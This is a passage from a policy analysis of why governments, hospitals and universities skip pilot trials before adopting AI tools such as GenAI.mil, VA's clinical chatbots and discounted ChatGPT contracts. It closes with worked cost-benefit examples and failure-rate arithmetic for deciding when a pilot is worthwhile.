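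The British government ran plenty of pilots but struggled to use the results. If nobody collects them, each department has to repeat the trial or trust the headline finding. Either way, much of the money spent on the first trial is wasted, and officials who see repeated pilots change nothing may reasonably lose patience with piloting.

### "Try-first" and the budget office's rules

The White House published its own AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. According to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan calls for a "dynamic, 'try-first' culture for AI across American industry", including regulated industries. The phrase refers to private companies, and the plan aims to create this culture partly through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed. A sandbox can be much like a pilot.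 *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the plan's blunter statement that the United States "must aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to stay ahead.

The plan's goals are nonbinding, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*. The binding rules for federal agencies came three months earlier, in a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. Officials presented the memo as a way to speed up adoption. In the White House (2025) announcement, the federal chief information officer's office blamed slow adoption largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that a fact sheet recast agencies' chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

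The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets out duties for agencies that use "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Uses presumed to be high-impact include diagnosing patients, deciding who can have a public benefit and identifying criminal suspects. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects real conditions. If the vendor keeps the model secret, the agency can send it queries and study the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment, have someone who did not work on the system review it, and get a signature from whoever accepts the risk.

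Once the system is running, the agency must keep monitoring it, train the people who operate it and, where appropriate, offer human review to the people it affects. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they were doing this, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the main testing duties carried over from the Biden administration.

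Pilots are exempt from these duties on four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency keeps a central record.
- Where possible, the people who may deal with the AI get enough notice to choose whether to take part.
- The agency still follows the ordinary safeguards where practicable.

Lighter paperwork for small trials sensibly gives officials a reason to start small. The chief AI officer can also waive individual duties for a full system if those duties would raise overall risks or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary. The weak point is that an official whose job is to promote AI also decides on these exceptions.

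A larger gap arises because the duties apply to uses of AI. An agency that buys software to rank benefit claims knows how it will use it and can classify that use, but a chatbot given to all staff has thousands of possible uses, most of them harmless. Drafting an email is not a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. If an employee has the chatbot summarise a disability claim for the official who will rule on it, the summary may well be one, but the agency may never find out.

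### A dollar per agency

On 6 August 2025, two weeks after the Action Plan, OpenAI offered every executive-branch agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for one dollar, under an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government. Anthropic and Google soon made similar offers. The Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* gives the earlier contract price as $191 per user per year. At that price, an agency with 10,000 employees would have paid $1.9 million, and a trial with 500 of them would have cost about $95,000. Under the new offer, either would cost one dollar, so a trial would save an agency no money.

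OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) cited two state pilots in support of the offer. Employees in Pennsylvania had saved an average of about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks, and 85% of participants in a 12-week trial at North Carolina's treasury department had reported a positive experience. Both trials were limited. The North Carolina figure measures satisfaction, and the Pennsylvania figure is nearly four times the British estimate for a similar kind of tool, which suggests that such estimates depend heavily on who takes part and how the organisers ask. A federal agency could not learn from either pilot how well the chatbot would handle tax cases or veterans' medical notes.

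GSA has since described the cheap year as a trial. When it announced a new agreement with OpenAI, GSA said that agencies had wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy purchase. Buying software for a large agency is slow, and the cheap year let officials avoid signing a long contract for a product nobody there had used. The offer also had an end date, when an agency would have to decide what to do next.

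The trial had a time limit but no limit on the number of users. An agency that opened ChatGPT to everyone had no comparison group, and ending the trial after a year would mean taking away a tool that many of its staff used every day. GSA assumes in its account that agencies will keep using the tools. As the first offers expire, it is renewing agreements "where appropriate" so that access continues.

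The new terms, which were due to start on 1 October 2026 and last 27 months, may lead to better decisions. Agencies get half off the price of the text they process, with no access fee or minimum order. Because they pay for what they use, they have a reason to ask which uses are worth the money, and a small trial now costs less than a large one. GSA puts the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion, with access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The savings figure overstates the benefit if it is measured against a full price that agencies would never have paid for everyone.

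### "I want YOU to use AI"

On 9 December 2025, Defense Department staff who logged in saw a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI" and linked to a site called GenAI.mil. The site offered a version of Google's Gemini that the department had cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* quotes a senior Army official as saying that people in the office wondered whether an adversary had hacked their computers. A memo from Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, confirmed that the site was genuine. "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day," he wrote. In the same message, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, he called the launch "a giant step toward mass AI adoption".

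The department had tested the platform's security, and it added ChatGPT in August 2026 after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Such tests matter a great deal to a military, but they show whether information could leak, not whether the chatbot helps or misleads a supply officer.

The Pentagon already had experience it could have used. In August 2023 it set up Task Force Lima to explore the uses and risks of generative AI, and parts of the military had run their own chatbots, including NIPRGPT and CamoGPT. Officials say only about 80,000 people were using generative AI before the launch, but the Special Operations Association of America's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* puts the figure for NIPRGPT alone at about 700,000. One count may cover current users and the other everyone who ever opened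 an account, but the smaller one makes the launch look more dramatic. If the larger is even roughly right, the military had already run a trial bigger than most pilots. It then began retiring NIPRGPT, and one defense official told DefenseScoop that people were furious because the replacement could do less.

Users reported problems within about a week. Several said they had received no training, although the War Department, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, had said at the launch that free training was available. A defense official warned that the chatbot drew by default on stored web pages, which could bring unreliable material into work that needed checked sources. Users could switch this off, but the official doubted that beginners would know to do so. The department presented the web connection as a way to reduce made-up answers. They could both be right, because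 web sources can correct a model's inventions while adding errors of their own. A short trial on real military documents could have shown which effect was larger.

Among other early users, an infantry corporal used GenAI.mil to write procedures for his whole company and said it covered points he had not thought of. A reservist found its 60-day training plans adequate, though they lacked military terminology. One senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use it until he had specific instructions.

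The individual services issued instructions later. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), issued six weeks after the launch, forbids personal, health and classified information on the platform and makes each user accountable for anything produced with it. The Navy made GenAI.mil its mandatory generative AI platform, and ExecutiveGov reports that all Navy commands had until 30 April 2026 to move to it.

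Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended the approach in June 2026. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), he recalled that staff had not known where to find AI tools or what they could use them for, and that the rules were unclear, "so we just blew through that". He argued that staff already used chatbots at home, so the department only had to give them one. He also compared the risks to those of a web browser, which people can misuse too. His point about home use is strong, as it was at California State University, but unclear rules were a reason to write clear ones before the launch.

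### What the Pentagon's numbers measure

The department's main evidence of success is the number of users, but its figures conflict. It announced more than a million unique users in the first two months. In June 2026 Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September a deputy undersecretary, James Mazol, said 1.7 million people had used the platform, about half a million of them nearly every day. Michael's 1.5 million was therefore probably the number who had ever used it.

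*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) then reported a still higher figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer. This weekly count exceeds Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the platform, so the two must differ in date or method. Mazol may have been repeating an older total, because the department had already announced 1.7 million at the end of August, when it added ChatGPT and Grok. The new chatbots could have attracted more people after that.

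Even by the lowest count, half a million people choose to use the platform almost daily, and they presumably find it useful for something. But when people are required to use a tool, their use is weaker evidence of its value. Michael gave one example of a gain, a yearly report to Congress that had taken staff 200 hours to draft and might now take five. That would be an enormous saving if the draft were accurate, which a pilot could have checked by comparing several such reports with ones written in the usual way. By June, 50,000 people, about 3% of the users Michael claimed, had signed up for training, and there was a waiting list.

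The scale has also strained the department's computing capacity. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department did not have enough capacity for AI in everything and needed to match models to tasks more deliberately. Offering the chatbot to a few commands first would have given the department an early estimate of how much computing each user needs.

Nothing the Pentagon learned before December could easily have stopped the launch of GenAI.mil. The budget office's memo was also a weak check, because it does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system and it exempts the Defense Department from publishing a list of its AI uses. Outsiders therefore have no public inventory showing how the department classifies its staff's uses of GenAI.mil. So far, most complaints have come from users talking to reporters, many of them anonymously.

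### The same notes under different rules

The memo does apply at VA, the veterans' department. VA gives its staff two general chatbots that they may use with patients' health information, Microsoft's Copilot Chat and its own VA GPT. It has also been piloting an AI scribe. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that clinicians were using the chatbots for much the same job as the scribe. In a sample of 135 instructions that staff had shared with each other, 79 were clinical, and the most common clinical uses were drafting notes and summarising a patient's care.

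VA classified the scribe as high-impact, which meant it required testing before use and human oversight. It did not classify the chatbots that way, so neither was required when they were used to write notes. VA's leaders told the inspectors that the chatbots were like search engines and that users were responsible for checking the results. The inspectors called the comparison flawed, because a search engine points to existing pages while a chatbot composes new text. The budget office's memo also weakens the argument that users are responsible for checking, since it allows AI to count as high-impact even when a person oversees the decision.

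FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* quotes the inspectors as saying that an emphasis on reducing barriers to innovation had "influenced oversight decisions". Leaders put quick access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. This is close to direct evidence for the policy-framing explanation, because the inspectors traced that choice to the goal the memo promoted.

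This case also supports the capability explanation more strongly than the earlier cases do. Under the same rules, VA piloted the single-purpose tool but gave everyone the general-purpose one, although clinicians used both to write notes. Vendor pressure is harder to see here because VA built one of the two chatbots itself.

Keeping patient information out of clinicians' personal accounts is a good reason to provide a chatbot, but VA could have done so and still marked the notes written with it. VA did not mark them, had no special way to report safety problems involving AI, and could not measure how widely clinicians used the chatbots. The inspectors identified a potential risk to patients, but without marked notes nobody could search the records to learn whether it had already harmed anyone. A wrong detail in a fluent note is also much easier to overlook than the lost orders at Spokane.

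The VA Office of Inspector General first warned about this in January 2026, while its review was still under way, and published its full findings in June. VA agreed to develop guidance on clinical use of the chatbots and update its systems for reporting safety problems. It also accepted the recommendation to evaluate the chatbots, which staff had long been using for patients' notes, as high-impact. That would subject them to the same testing requirements as the scribe.

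## Capability, vendors or policy: which explains the skipped pilots

The VA piloted a single-purpose AI scribe but gave everyone a general-purpose chatbot, which suggests that whether a tool gets a trial depends on its breadth. Not all of the other cases fit this pattern.

| Case | Who decided | Test before full access | Money or deadline | Breadth of the tool | Who found the failures, and when |
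|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, 1880s to 1920s | Each factory owner | Often one motor or one group of machines | High cost; power companies wanted daytime customers | Broad | Owners, as they went along |
| GM's robots, 1980s | Chief executive and board | None in a working plant | Japanese competition; plenty of cash | Narrow | Plant staff and managers, within about a year |
| Mammogram software, from 1998 | Each radiology practice | FDA review, largely on old images | Extra Medicare fee | Narrow | Researchers, nine years after approval |
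| US electronic health records, 2009 | Congress | A federal trial that had not yet begun | Payments that shrank for latecomers | Fairly broad | Researchers, some of them before the law |
| VA's record system, 2018 | VA secretary | None before the contract; one hospital then went first | $10 billion contract | Fairly broad | Hospital staff, in four days |
| Los Angeles iPads, 2013 | Superintendent and school board | Small trials of unfinished lessons | New state tests; promise of equal access | Broad | Pupils, within days; evaluators, within a year |
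| Peru's laptops, 2008 | National government | None that reported in time | Promise to poor children | Broad | Economists, after about four years |
| South Korea's AI textbooks, 2025 | Education ministry | Trials of other software | Fixed launch date | Narrow | Pupils, at once; auditors, within the year |
| Epic's sepsis model, 2018 | Each hospital | Mainly the vendor's own | Came with the record system | Narrow | University researchers, after three years |
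| AI scribes at UCLA and UW Health, 2024 | Each health system | Randomised trials | UCLA planned a launch for spring 2025 | One job, general model | Trial staff, before wide use |
| Parkview's 18 features, 2025 | Health system's managers | Limited pilots, results not reported | Features built into its record system | Broad as a set | No failures reported |
| ChatGPT at Cal State, 2025 | Chancellor's office | None outside that office | Steep discount; wish to be first | Broad | Students and lecturers, in the first year |
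| Copilot in British government, 2024 | Government Digital Service | Three months with 20,000 staff | No deadline | Broad | Evaluators, within a year |
| GenAI.mil, 2025 | Defense secretary | Security tests | Race with foreign rivals | Broad | Users, within about a week |
| VA's chatbots, by 2026 | VA's leaders | No required test of clinical use | Drive to remove barriers | Broad | Inspectors, from January 2026 |

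A product's breadth is neither necessary nor sufficient for skipping a pilot. GM's robots, the mammogram software, the sepsis model and the Korean textbooks all had specific jobs. A trial could have counted badly painted cars, cancers found, sepsis cases caught or pupils who logged in, but the people in charge went ahead without one. The British government, meanwhile, ran a three-month trial of Copilot, one of the broadest products an office can buy.

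The table cannot show how often institutions skip pilots. Most of these cases are on record because journalists, auditors or researchers took an interest, and they are more interested in failures. A college that tried a chatbot in two departments and quietly dropped it would probably not be on record.

Comparing two decisions by the same institution gives better evidence because more of the context stays the same. South Korea's ministry piloted its plain digital textbooks but not the AI versions. Both were subject textbooks, but the AI programme had a fixed launch date and aimed to be first in the world. This suggests that policy framing explains the skipped pilot, though ministers had changed in between. Cal State also treated ChatGPT differently from its home-built tools, but that comparison is less useful because ChatGPT was broader, heavily discounted and good for publicity, so the effects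 of these factors are hard to separate.

The best evidence for the capability explanation is still that VA treated its scribe and its chatbots differently. The chatbots' wide range of uses helped them get past a procedure that officials had designed for tools with a known use.

### What breadth changes

Because a general-purpose tool has many uses, a trial of it has no one obvious result to measure, and the findings depend heavily on who takes part. Chatterji and colleagues found that early-career workers send ChatGPT many more messages than senior workers, and that marketing and communications staff send more than executives. A pilot among department heads, who are often the easiest people to recruit, could therefore make the tool look less useful than it would be to their assistants. A trial of volunteers could overstate its usefulness.

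Breadth also makes it cheap to add users. Each iPad cost Los Angeles $768 and had to reach a particular child, while a chatbot user needs only an account. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) attributes AI's fast spread partly to its running on equipment people already have and needing no special training. Anthropic sells such a system, but the point is hard to dispute. Starting small therefore saves much less on a chatbot than on a record system.

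The largest change is that staff and students start using AI without waiting for a decision. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. Among EU respondents in education, 86% had used AI at work, but only 22% said their organisation had adopted it. The gap among education workers elsewhere was smaller but still large. In Britain, 70% had used AI and 27% reported official adoption, compared with 83% and 32% in the United States.

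Esnaashari and colleagues published these figures in November 2026 but collected the answers in March 2025, so both numbers have probably risen since. The EU education figures come from about 230 people who had signed up to a website that pays for survey answers. They answered in English and were probably keener on technology than their colleagues. The 86% also includes people who had tried AI and stopped. Even if the true share of users were half as large, it would still be about double the share reporting official adoption.

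A school that delays an official chatbot for a year to run a trial may therefore not delay use by much. It mostly delays training, privacy terms and rules. Many staff already lacked these, since more than half of the respondents said there was too little guidance on AI. Only 8% of the British respondents had heard of the government's generative AI framework, published over a year earlier.

But the survey also shows that staff use does not force an employer to skip a pilot. Private use gives managers an argument for hurrying, which they can ignore. Across all EU professions, 65% of respondents used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. Many said their organisation was increasingly optimistic about AI but had no plan to adopt it. Some respondents may not have known about official projects, but most of these employers seem to have been doing nothing.

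### Sellers and the power of defaults

Vendor pressure does not appear to be the main cause, because institutions also skipped pilots when sellers weren't pushing them. GM was more eager to buy robots than anyone was to sell them, and the Korean ministry recruited its own publishers. VA built one of its chatbots itself and still opened it to everyone. Microsoft was selling Copilot to British departments and DAX to UCLA, yet both ran careful trials.

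Vendors matter mostly because they remove occasions when somebody might ask for evidence. Cal State signed with OpenAI without inviting bids, so no competitor had a reason to demand a side-by-side test. Nominal prices, such as the one dollar OpenAI asked of each federal agency, remove the budget objections that usually prompt a closer look.

Bundling goes further, because the customer may never decide to adopt AI. For example, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the country's consumer regulator, sued Microsoft in October 2025 after it added Copilot to its Personal and Family subscriptions, which include Word and Excel, and raised the yearly price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers that they could either accept this or cancel.

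Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan with the old features at the old price. According to the ACCC, subscribers saw it only after they had selected "Cancel subscription" and moved on to the next page. iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reports that Microsoft apologised and offered refunds within days of the lawsuit. The company is still contesting the case and, according to Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), has filed its defence.

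Britain's competition regulator opened a similar investigation on 29 July 2026. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the British prices as £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without it. Microsoft moved customers to the more expensive plan at renewal unless they opted out.

Both regulators are examining household plans. The Australian case excludes business subscriptions, so it isn't evidence about how Microsoft treats hospitals or ministries, which have staff to review contracts. It does show how a default can lead people to adopt a product by doing nothing. Hospitals face a milder version when new AI features arrive in a record system they already own. The sepsis model and Parkview's 18 features both reached clinicians this way, and no politician had set a deadline for either. A manager still had to switch them on,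 but that is a much smaller step than buying a product.

Hospitals can resist defaults, and many test such models on their own patients. Defaults probably explain why so many hospitals had the sepsis model before outsiders tested it, but not why only some of them checked it.

### Subsidies, deadlines, mandates and races

Governments and leaders can speed up adoption in several ways, which affect pilots differently. A subsidy makes waiting expensive but still lets the institution decide. Medicare's payments for mammogram software and electronic records both worked this way.

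A deadline can make a useful pilot impossible. South Korea's schedule left barely three months between approving its AI textbooks and launching them, too little time for a trial lasting a school term. A mandate overrules people who might have held back, as GM's central decision did at its plants. The Korean ministry at first intended to require the textbooks in every school, and the US Navy ordered its commands to move to GenAI.mil.

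Calling adoption a race sets no deadline, so its effect is vaguer, but it still makes every month of testing look like lost ground. The VA inspectors' report on the chatbots remains the clearest documentary evidence for the policy-framing explanation.

Leaders partly created some of these deadlines themselves. Los Angeles needed devices for the new state tests, but pupils could share them, so John Deasy's promise of one device per pupil went well beyond what the tests required. Leaders who are already convinced tend to set early dates, so an early date may result from the same conviction that led them to skip the pilot.

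Policy framing, by company leaders as well as governments, best fits GM, Los Angeles, Peru, South Korea and the Pentagon. In each case, leaders had committed to the full programme before any trial could produce results. Policy framing does not fit the sepsis model or Parkview, which supplier defaults explain better. Cal State had elements of both, since its leaders were keen to be first and its supplier offered a price that rivals could not match. The tools' wide range of uses also made it easier to skip a pilot at Cal State, the Pentagon and VA, because nobody had an obvious question that a trial had to answer.

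### Copying other institutions

Institutions also copy one another. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three reasons organisations in the same field grow alike: coercive pressure from governments and others they depend on, imitation of apparently successful organisations when the right course is uncertain, and the shared standards of a profession. A university president who doesn't know how chatbots will affect teaching can still avoid looking worse than a neighbouring university by adopting them too.

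In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed with their theory of information cascades that imitation can be reasonable and still go wrong. Suppose universities decide one after another whether to buy a chatbot, and each has a private impression of its value that is right 60% of the time. Each can see what earlier universities decided but not why. The first university follows its own impression. The second also follows its own impression if it agrees with the first university's decision, and otherwise tosses a coin.

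If the first two universities buy, a third will buy even if its own impression is bad, because two purchases are stronger evidence than one impression. The fourth learns nothing from the third's purchase, so it and every later university are in the same position. Under these assumptions, the group ends up copying the right choice about 63% of the time and the wrong one about 37%. A hundred universities then do barely better than one acting on its own impression, although their pooled impressions would almost certainly have given the right answer.

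Bikhchandani and his colleagues also found that such cascades break easily when new public information arrives. A published pilot provides such information because it shows others the evidence as well as the decision. Much of its value therefore goes to institutions that did not pay for it, which gives each institution a reason to let another run the trial. It also gives governments a reason to fund trials and publish the results, including poor ones.

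The cases offer only modest evidence of copying. VA chose the Defense Department's record system when that department had barely started using it, although sharing records was a good reason in itself. The University of California bought ChatGPT after Cal State did, but the much lower price may explain that. South Korea and Cal State boasted of being first, which is nearly the opposite of copying, though such announcements may prompt others to follow.

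Professional standards can encourage institutions to run pilots. UCLA and UW Health had clinical researchers who knew how to run randomised trials and expected to publish. Cal State's faculty had similar skills, and many of them later studied AI in their own courses, but officials in the chancellor's office made the purchase. Whether an institution runs a pilot may depend as much on who takes part in the decision as on the product.

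### Fast adoption and skipped pilots

The speed of AI's spread doesn't show whether institutions are being careful, though people often cite it as proof that they no longer are. Mammogram software spread slowly and largely untested, while UW Health extended its AI scribe quickly after a good trial.

Estimates of how fast AI has spread depend on what one counts and from what date. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) measures from each technology's first usable product, which it dates to 1977 for personal computers, 1995 for the commercial internet and 2019 for generative AI. After seven years, 25% of employed Americans used a computer at work. The internet reached 42% after about six years, and generative AI reached 45% by the second quarter of 2026, seven years after its start. On this measure, AI has spread about as fast as the internet and much faster than the computer,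 which took 16 years to reach a similar level.

How fast adoption looks depends heavily on the starting date. AI took only about three and a half years to reach 45% if we count from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Appel and colleagues say AI reached in two years the adoption that took the internet around five, and Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Personal computers also look quicker if we count from IBM's 1981 model, because they then took only three years to reach the 25% figure.

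Whether people use a tool at all is also a weak measure. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that 62% of Americans used generative AI in May 2026. Nearly 90% of those users used it every week, but only about a quarter used it every day. Two recent surveys of use at work show a continued rise, while one shows a fall.

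Firms lag behind their workers in using AI. According to Esposito and Zhang, 3.7% of American businesses with employees used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10% did in October 2025. The Census Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, which immediately raised the figure to 17%, and it had reached 24% by October 2026. The change in the question therefore accounts for about a third of the apparent rise since 2023.

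By contrast, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a 2026 McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, while the Census Bureau covers American businesses of every size, including many small shops and contractors. The Census figure is the better guide to the typical firm, though McKinsey's may better reflect the large organisations that hire consultants.

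Deep use is rarer still, even among the biggest companies. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade what about 500 large, US-listed companies wrote about AI in their annual reports to regulators. They rated 11% as having built AI deeply into their business in 2025 and another 10% as using it in production. Technology companies made up two-thirds of the two groups combined. Companies face penalties for misleading statements in these reports, so they have less room to exaggerate than in a press release. However, a company could also use AI heavily and write little about it.

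These figures suggest that most organisations have been slower than the famous cases imply. Signing a contract for half a million accounts is much quicker than changing how half a million people work.

### Whether high-stakes uses spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case that AI will spread gradually in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, deciding to adopt them and wider diffusion, and argue that each moves at its own pace. Diffusion is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as forecasting crime or child abuse. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old.

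"AI as Normal Technology" gives safety as a major reason for slow adoption. A complex model is hard to test for every condition it will meet, and regulators such as the FDA enforce caution. The paper also questions whether people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and a computer cost far more than a free account.

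Narayanan and Kapoor later added in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that making a tool available doesn't mean people use it well. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on a given day. In a survey, most American doctors reported using AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice law, professional codes and device regulation to prevent most irresponsible use.

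Official statistics show the same unevenness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts, puts reported AI use in the United States at 18% in the information sector and 1.4% in construction and agriculture. It says general-purpose AI has spread faster in the United States than the internet did, but predicts that cost, the work of connecting AI to existing systems and slow-moving institutions will hold some uses back. In the EU, adoption had passed 40% by 2025 in information and communication and in professional and scientific services, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*. These sectors differ in how much of their work is done on screens as well as in how dangerous mistakes are, so caution explains only part of the gap.

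The cases here are less reassuring about high-stakes uses. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Epic's sepsis model as an example of how hard such tools are to test, but the model's adoption also shows that a high-stakes tool can spread quickly when it comes with software that hospitals already own.

General-purpose tools adopted for low-stakes tasks can also end up in high-stakes work, as VA's chatbots did. A note that omits an allergy can hurt a patient even if a doctor still makes every decision. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that few doctors will leave diagnoses to a chatbot, but the distinction between mundane and consequential tasks is less clear in a clinic than in a survey.

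*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, disputes the comparison with older technologies. It argues that AI resembles smartphones, search engines and social media, which spread in years rather than decades. It adds that surveys of adults miss much of the use inside companies, and that slow institutions are evidence about institutions rather than about AI. That last argument matters for predicting how much change AI will eventually bring. The question of pilots, however, is about how institutions behave, and the reply largely concedes that they move slowly.

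Narayanan and Kapoor also make a concession that bears more directly on pilots. They first dismissed the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast as an illusion, but later decided that it had a real cause. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s waited for prices to fall and practised at work or at a friend's house before they bought a computer. Now a new feature reaches everyone on the same day, so people have to actively choose not to use it. The old delays gave people time to learn without anybody planning it, and an institution that wants that time today has to create it deliberately.

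### When skipping a pilot is the right choice

As a simple rule, a tool is worth piloting only when *q* × *L* is greater than *C* + *D*. Here *q* is the chance that the pilot will change the decision, *L* is the loss the institution avoids if the decision changes, *C* is the cost of running the pilot, and *D* is the value of the benefits that people outside the pilot miss while they wait.

All four are estimates, and *q* is the easiest to get wrong. It depends on how likely the tool is to disappoint, whether the trial can detect this, and whether anyone will act on the result. If a minister has already promised the tool to everybody, *q* is close to zero and a pilot wastes money, which is why Jowell's panel advised against running one then. The remedy in that case is to delay the promise.

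*L* should include only losses that the institution couldn't have avoided by stopping later, so it depends on how easily the decision can be reversed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town council with 2,000 staff is considering a writing assistant at $10 per person per month, on a contract it can cancel at any time. The council thinks there is a 20% chance that a three-month pilot would persuade it not to buy. Without a pilot, it would notice the problem at a six-month review and cancel, having wasted $120,000 on licences and perhaps $30,000 of staff time. The pilot would cost $25,000, and the staff outside it would miss benefits that the council expects to be worth $45,000.

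- Expected loss avoided: 0.2 × $150,000 = $30,000
- Cost of the pilot plus delay: $25,000 + $45,000 = $70,000

The council should skip the pilot, give everyone the assistant and make sure the six-month review happens. A pilot would be worthwhile only if the council thought there was at least a 47% chance of changing its mind.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group of ten hospitals is replacing its patient record system and will shut down the old one as each hospital switches. The group also estimates a 20% chance that a pilot would change its plans. If the new system proved faulty after all ten had switched, repairs, lost income and harm to patients would cost $60 million more than if the group had found the faults at one hospital. A year's pilot would cost $3 million, and the other hospitals would lose $5 million in benefits by waiting.

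- Expected loss avoided: 0.2 × $60 million = $12 million
- Cost of the pilot plus delay: $3 million + $5 million = $8 million

The hospitals should run the pilot even if the chance of it changing their plans is only 14%. If they could keep the old system ready for a quick return, the avoidable loss might fall to $20 million. The expected saving from the pilot would then be $4 million, and it would no longer be worth running, provided that keeping the old system cost little. Being able to return reliably to the old system can therefore replace a pilot, which is one reason to be wary of retiring old systems early.

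The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a similar conclusion for whole economies. As Yu and colleagues summarise Acemoglu and Lensman's model, gradual adoption is best when a new technology might cause a disaster, because people learn more about the risk with each period that passes without one. The model also implies that adoption should be slower when the technology promises faster growth, provided that the possible damage is large. The usual political argument is the opposite, that a more powerful technology should be adopted faster.

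The rule also shows how each pressure affects the person deciding. A seller's discount shrinks the part of *L* that appears in the budget, and an expiring offer adds to *D*. A race or a deadline inflates *D*, sometimes well beyond the benefit users would lose by waiting. A manager who sees other institutions buying concludes that *q* must be small. The breadth of general-purpose AI raises *C*, because a trial has to cover many uses, and makes *L* very hard to estimate.

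That last problem could easily change the council's answer. The council assumed in its calculation that staff would use the assistant for letters and reports. If some start using it to draft decisions on housing benefit, wrongful refusals and appeals could push the avoidable loss past $350,000, the level above which a pilot is worthwhile. The council may not know about this use. Cancelling the contract would not undo the refusals, just as cancelling a university's chatbot would not make up for a year in which students learned less.

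An institution can set different rules for different uses. It can give all its staff a chatbot for routine writing, where mistakes do little harm and people would use their own accounts anyway, and require a trial before anyone uses it for medical notes, benefit decisions or marking. This would take more work than a single announcement, because managers would need to find out what people do with the tool and enforce the boundary. But staff would still get quick access for routine work, and the institution would handle sensitive material such as patient records with more care.

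## What skipping a pilot does to the chance of catching failures

A pilot is worth running only if it has a fair chance of changing the decision, which depends on whether the tool's faults show up during the trial. Some faults appear within hours, some are too rare to appear in a small trial, and some do damage so gradually that nobody can see it in any single case.

### How many uses it takes to see a fault

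Suppose a tool fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and one failure doesn't change the chance of another. The chance that one use goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* uses all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A tool that produces no failures in *n* uses may still fail at a low rate, and the same formula gives an upper bound on that rate. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, so an institution can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below that.

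Suppose a government department has 25,000 staff who each use a chatbot ten times a day, for a total of 250,000 daily uses. If the chatbot makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 uses, a pilot of 3,000 uses before the full rollout would have a 95% chance of including at least one such mistake, and would include three on average. Without a pilot, staff would encounter 250 of these mistakes every day. If the department took 30 days to notice, staff would have encountered 7,500.

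If a mistake happens once in a million uses, the pilot will almost certainly not reveal it, but the full rollout, at about 250,000 uses a day, will produce a case about every four days.

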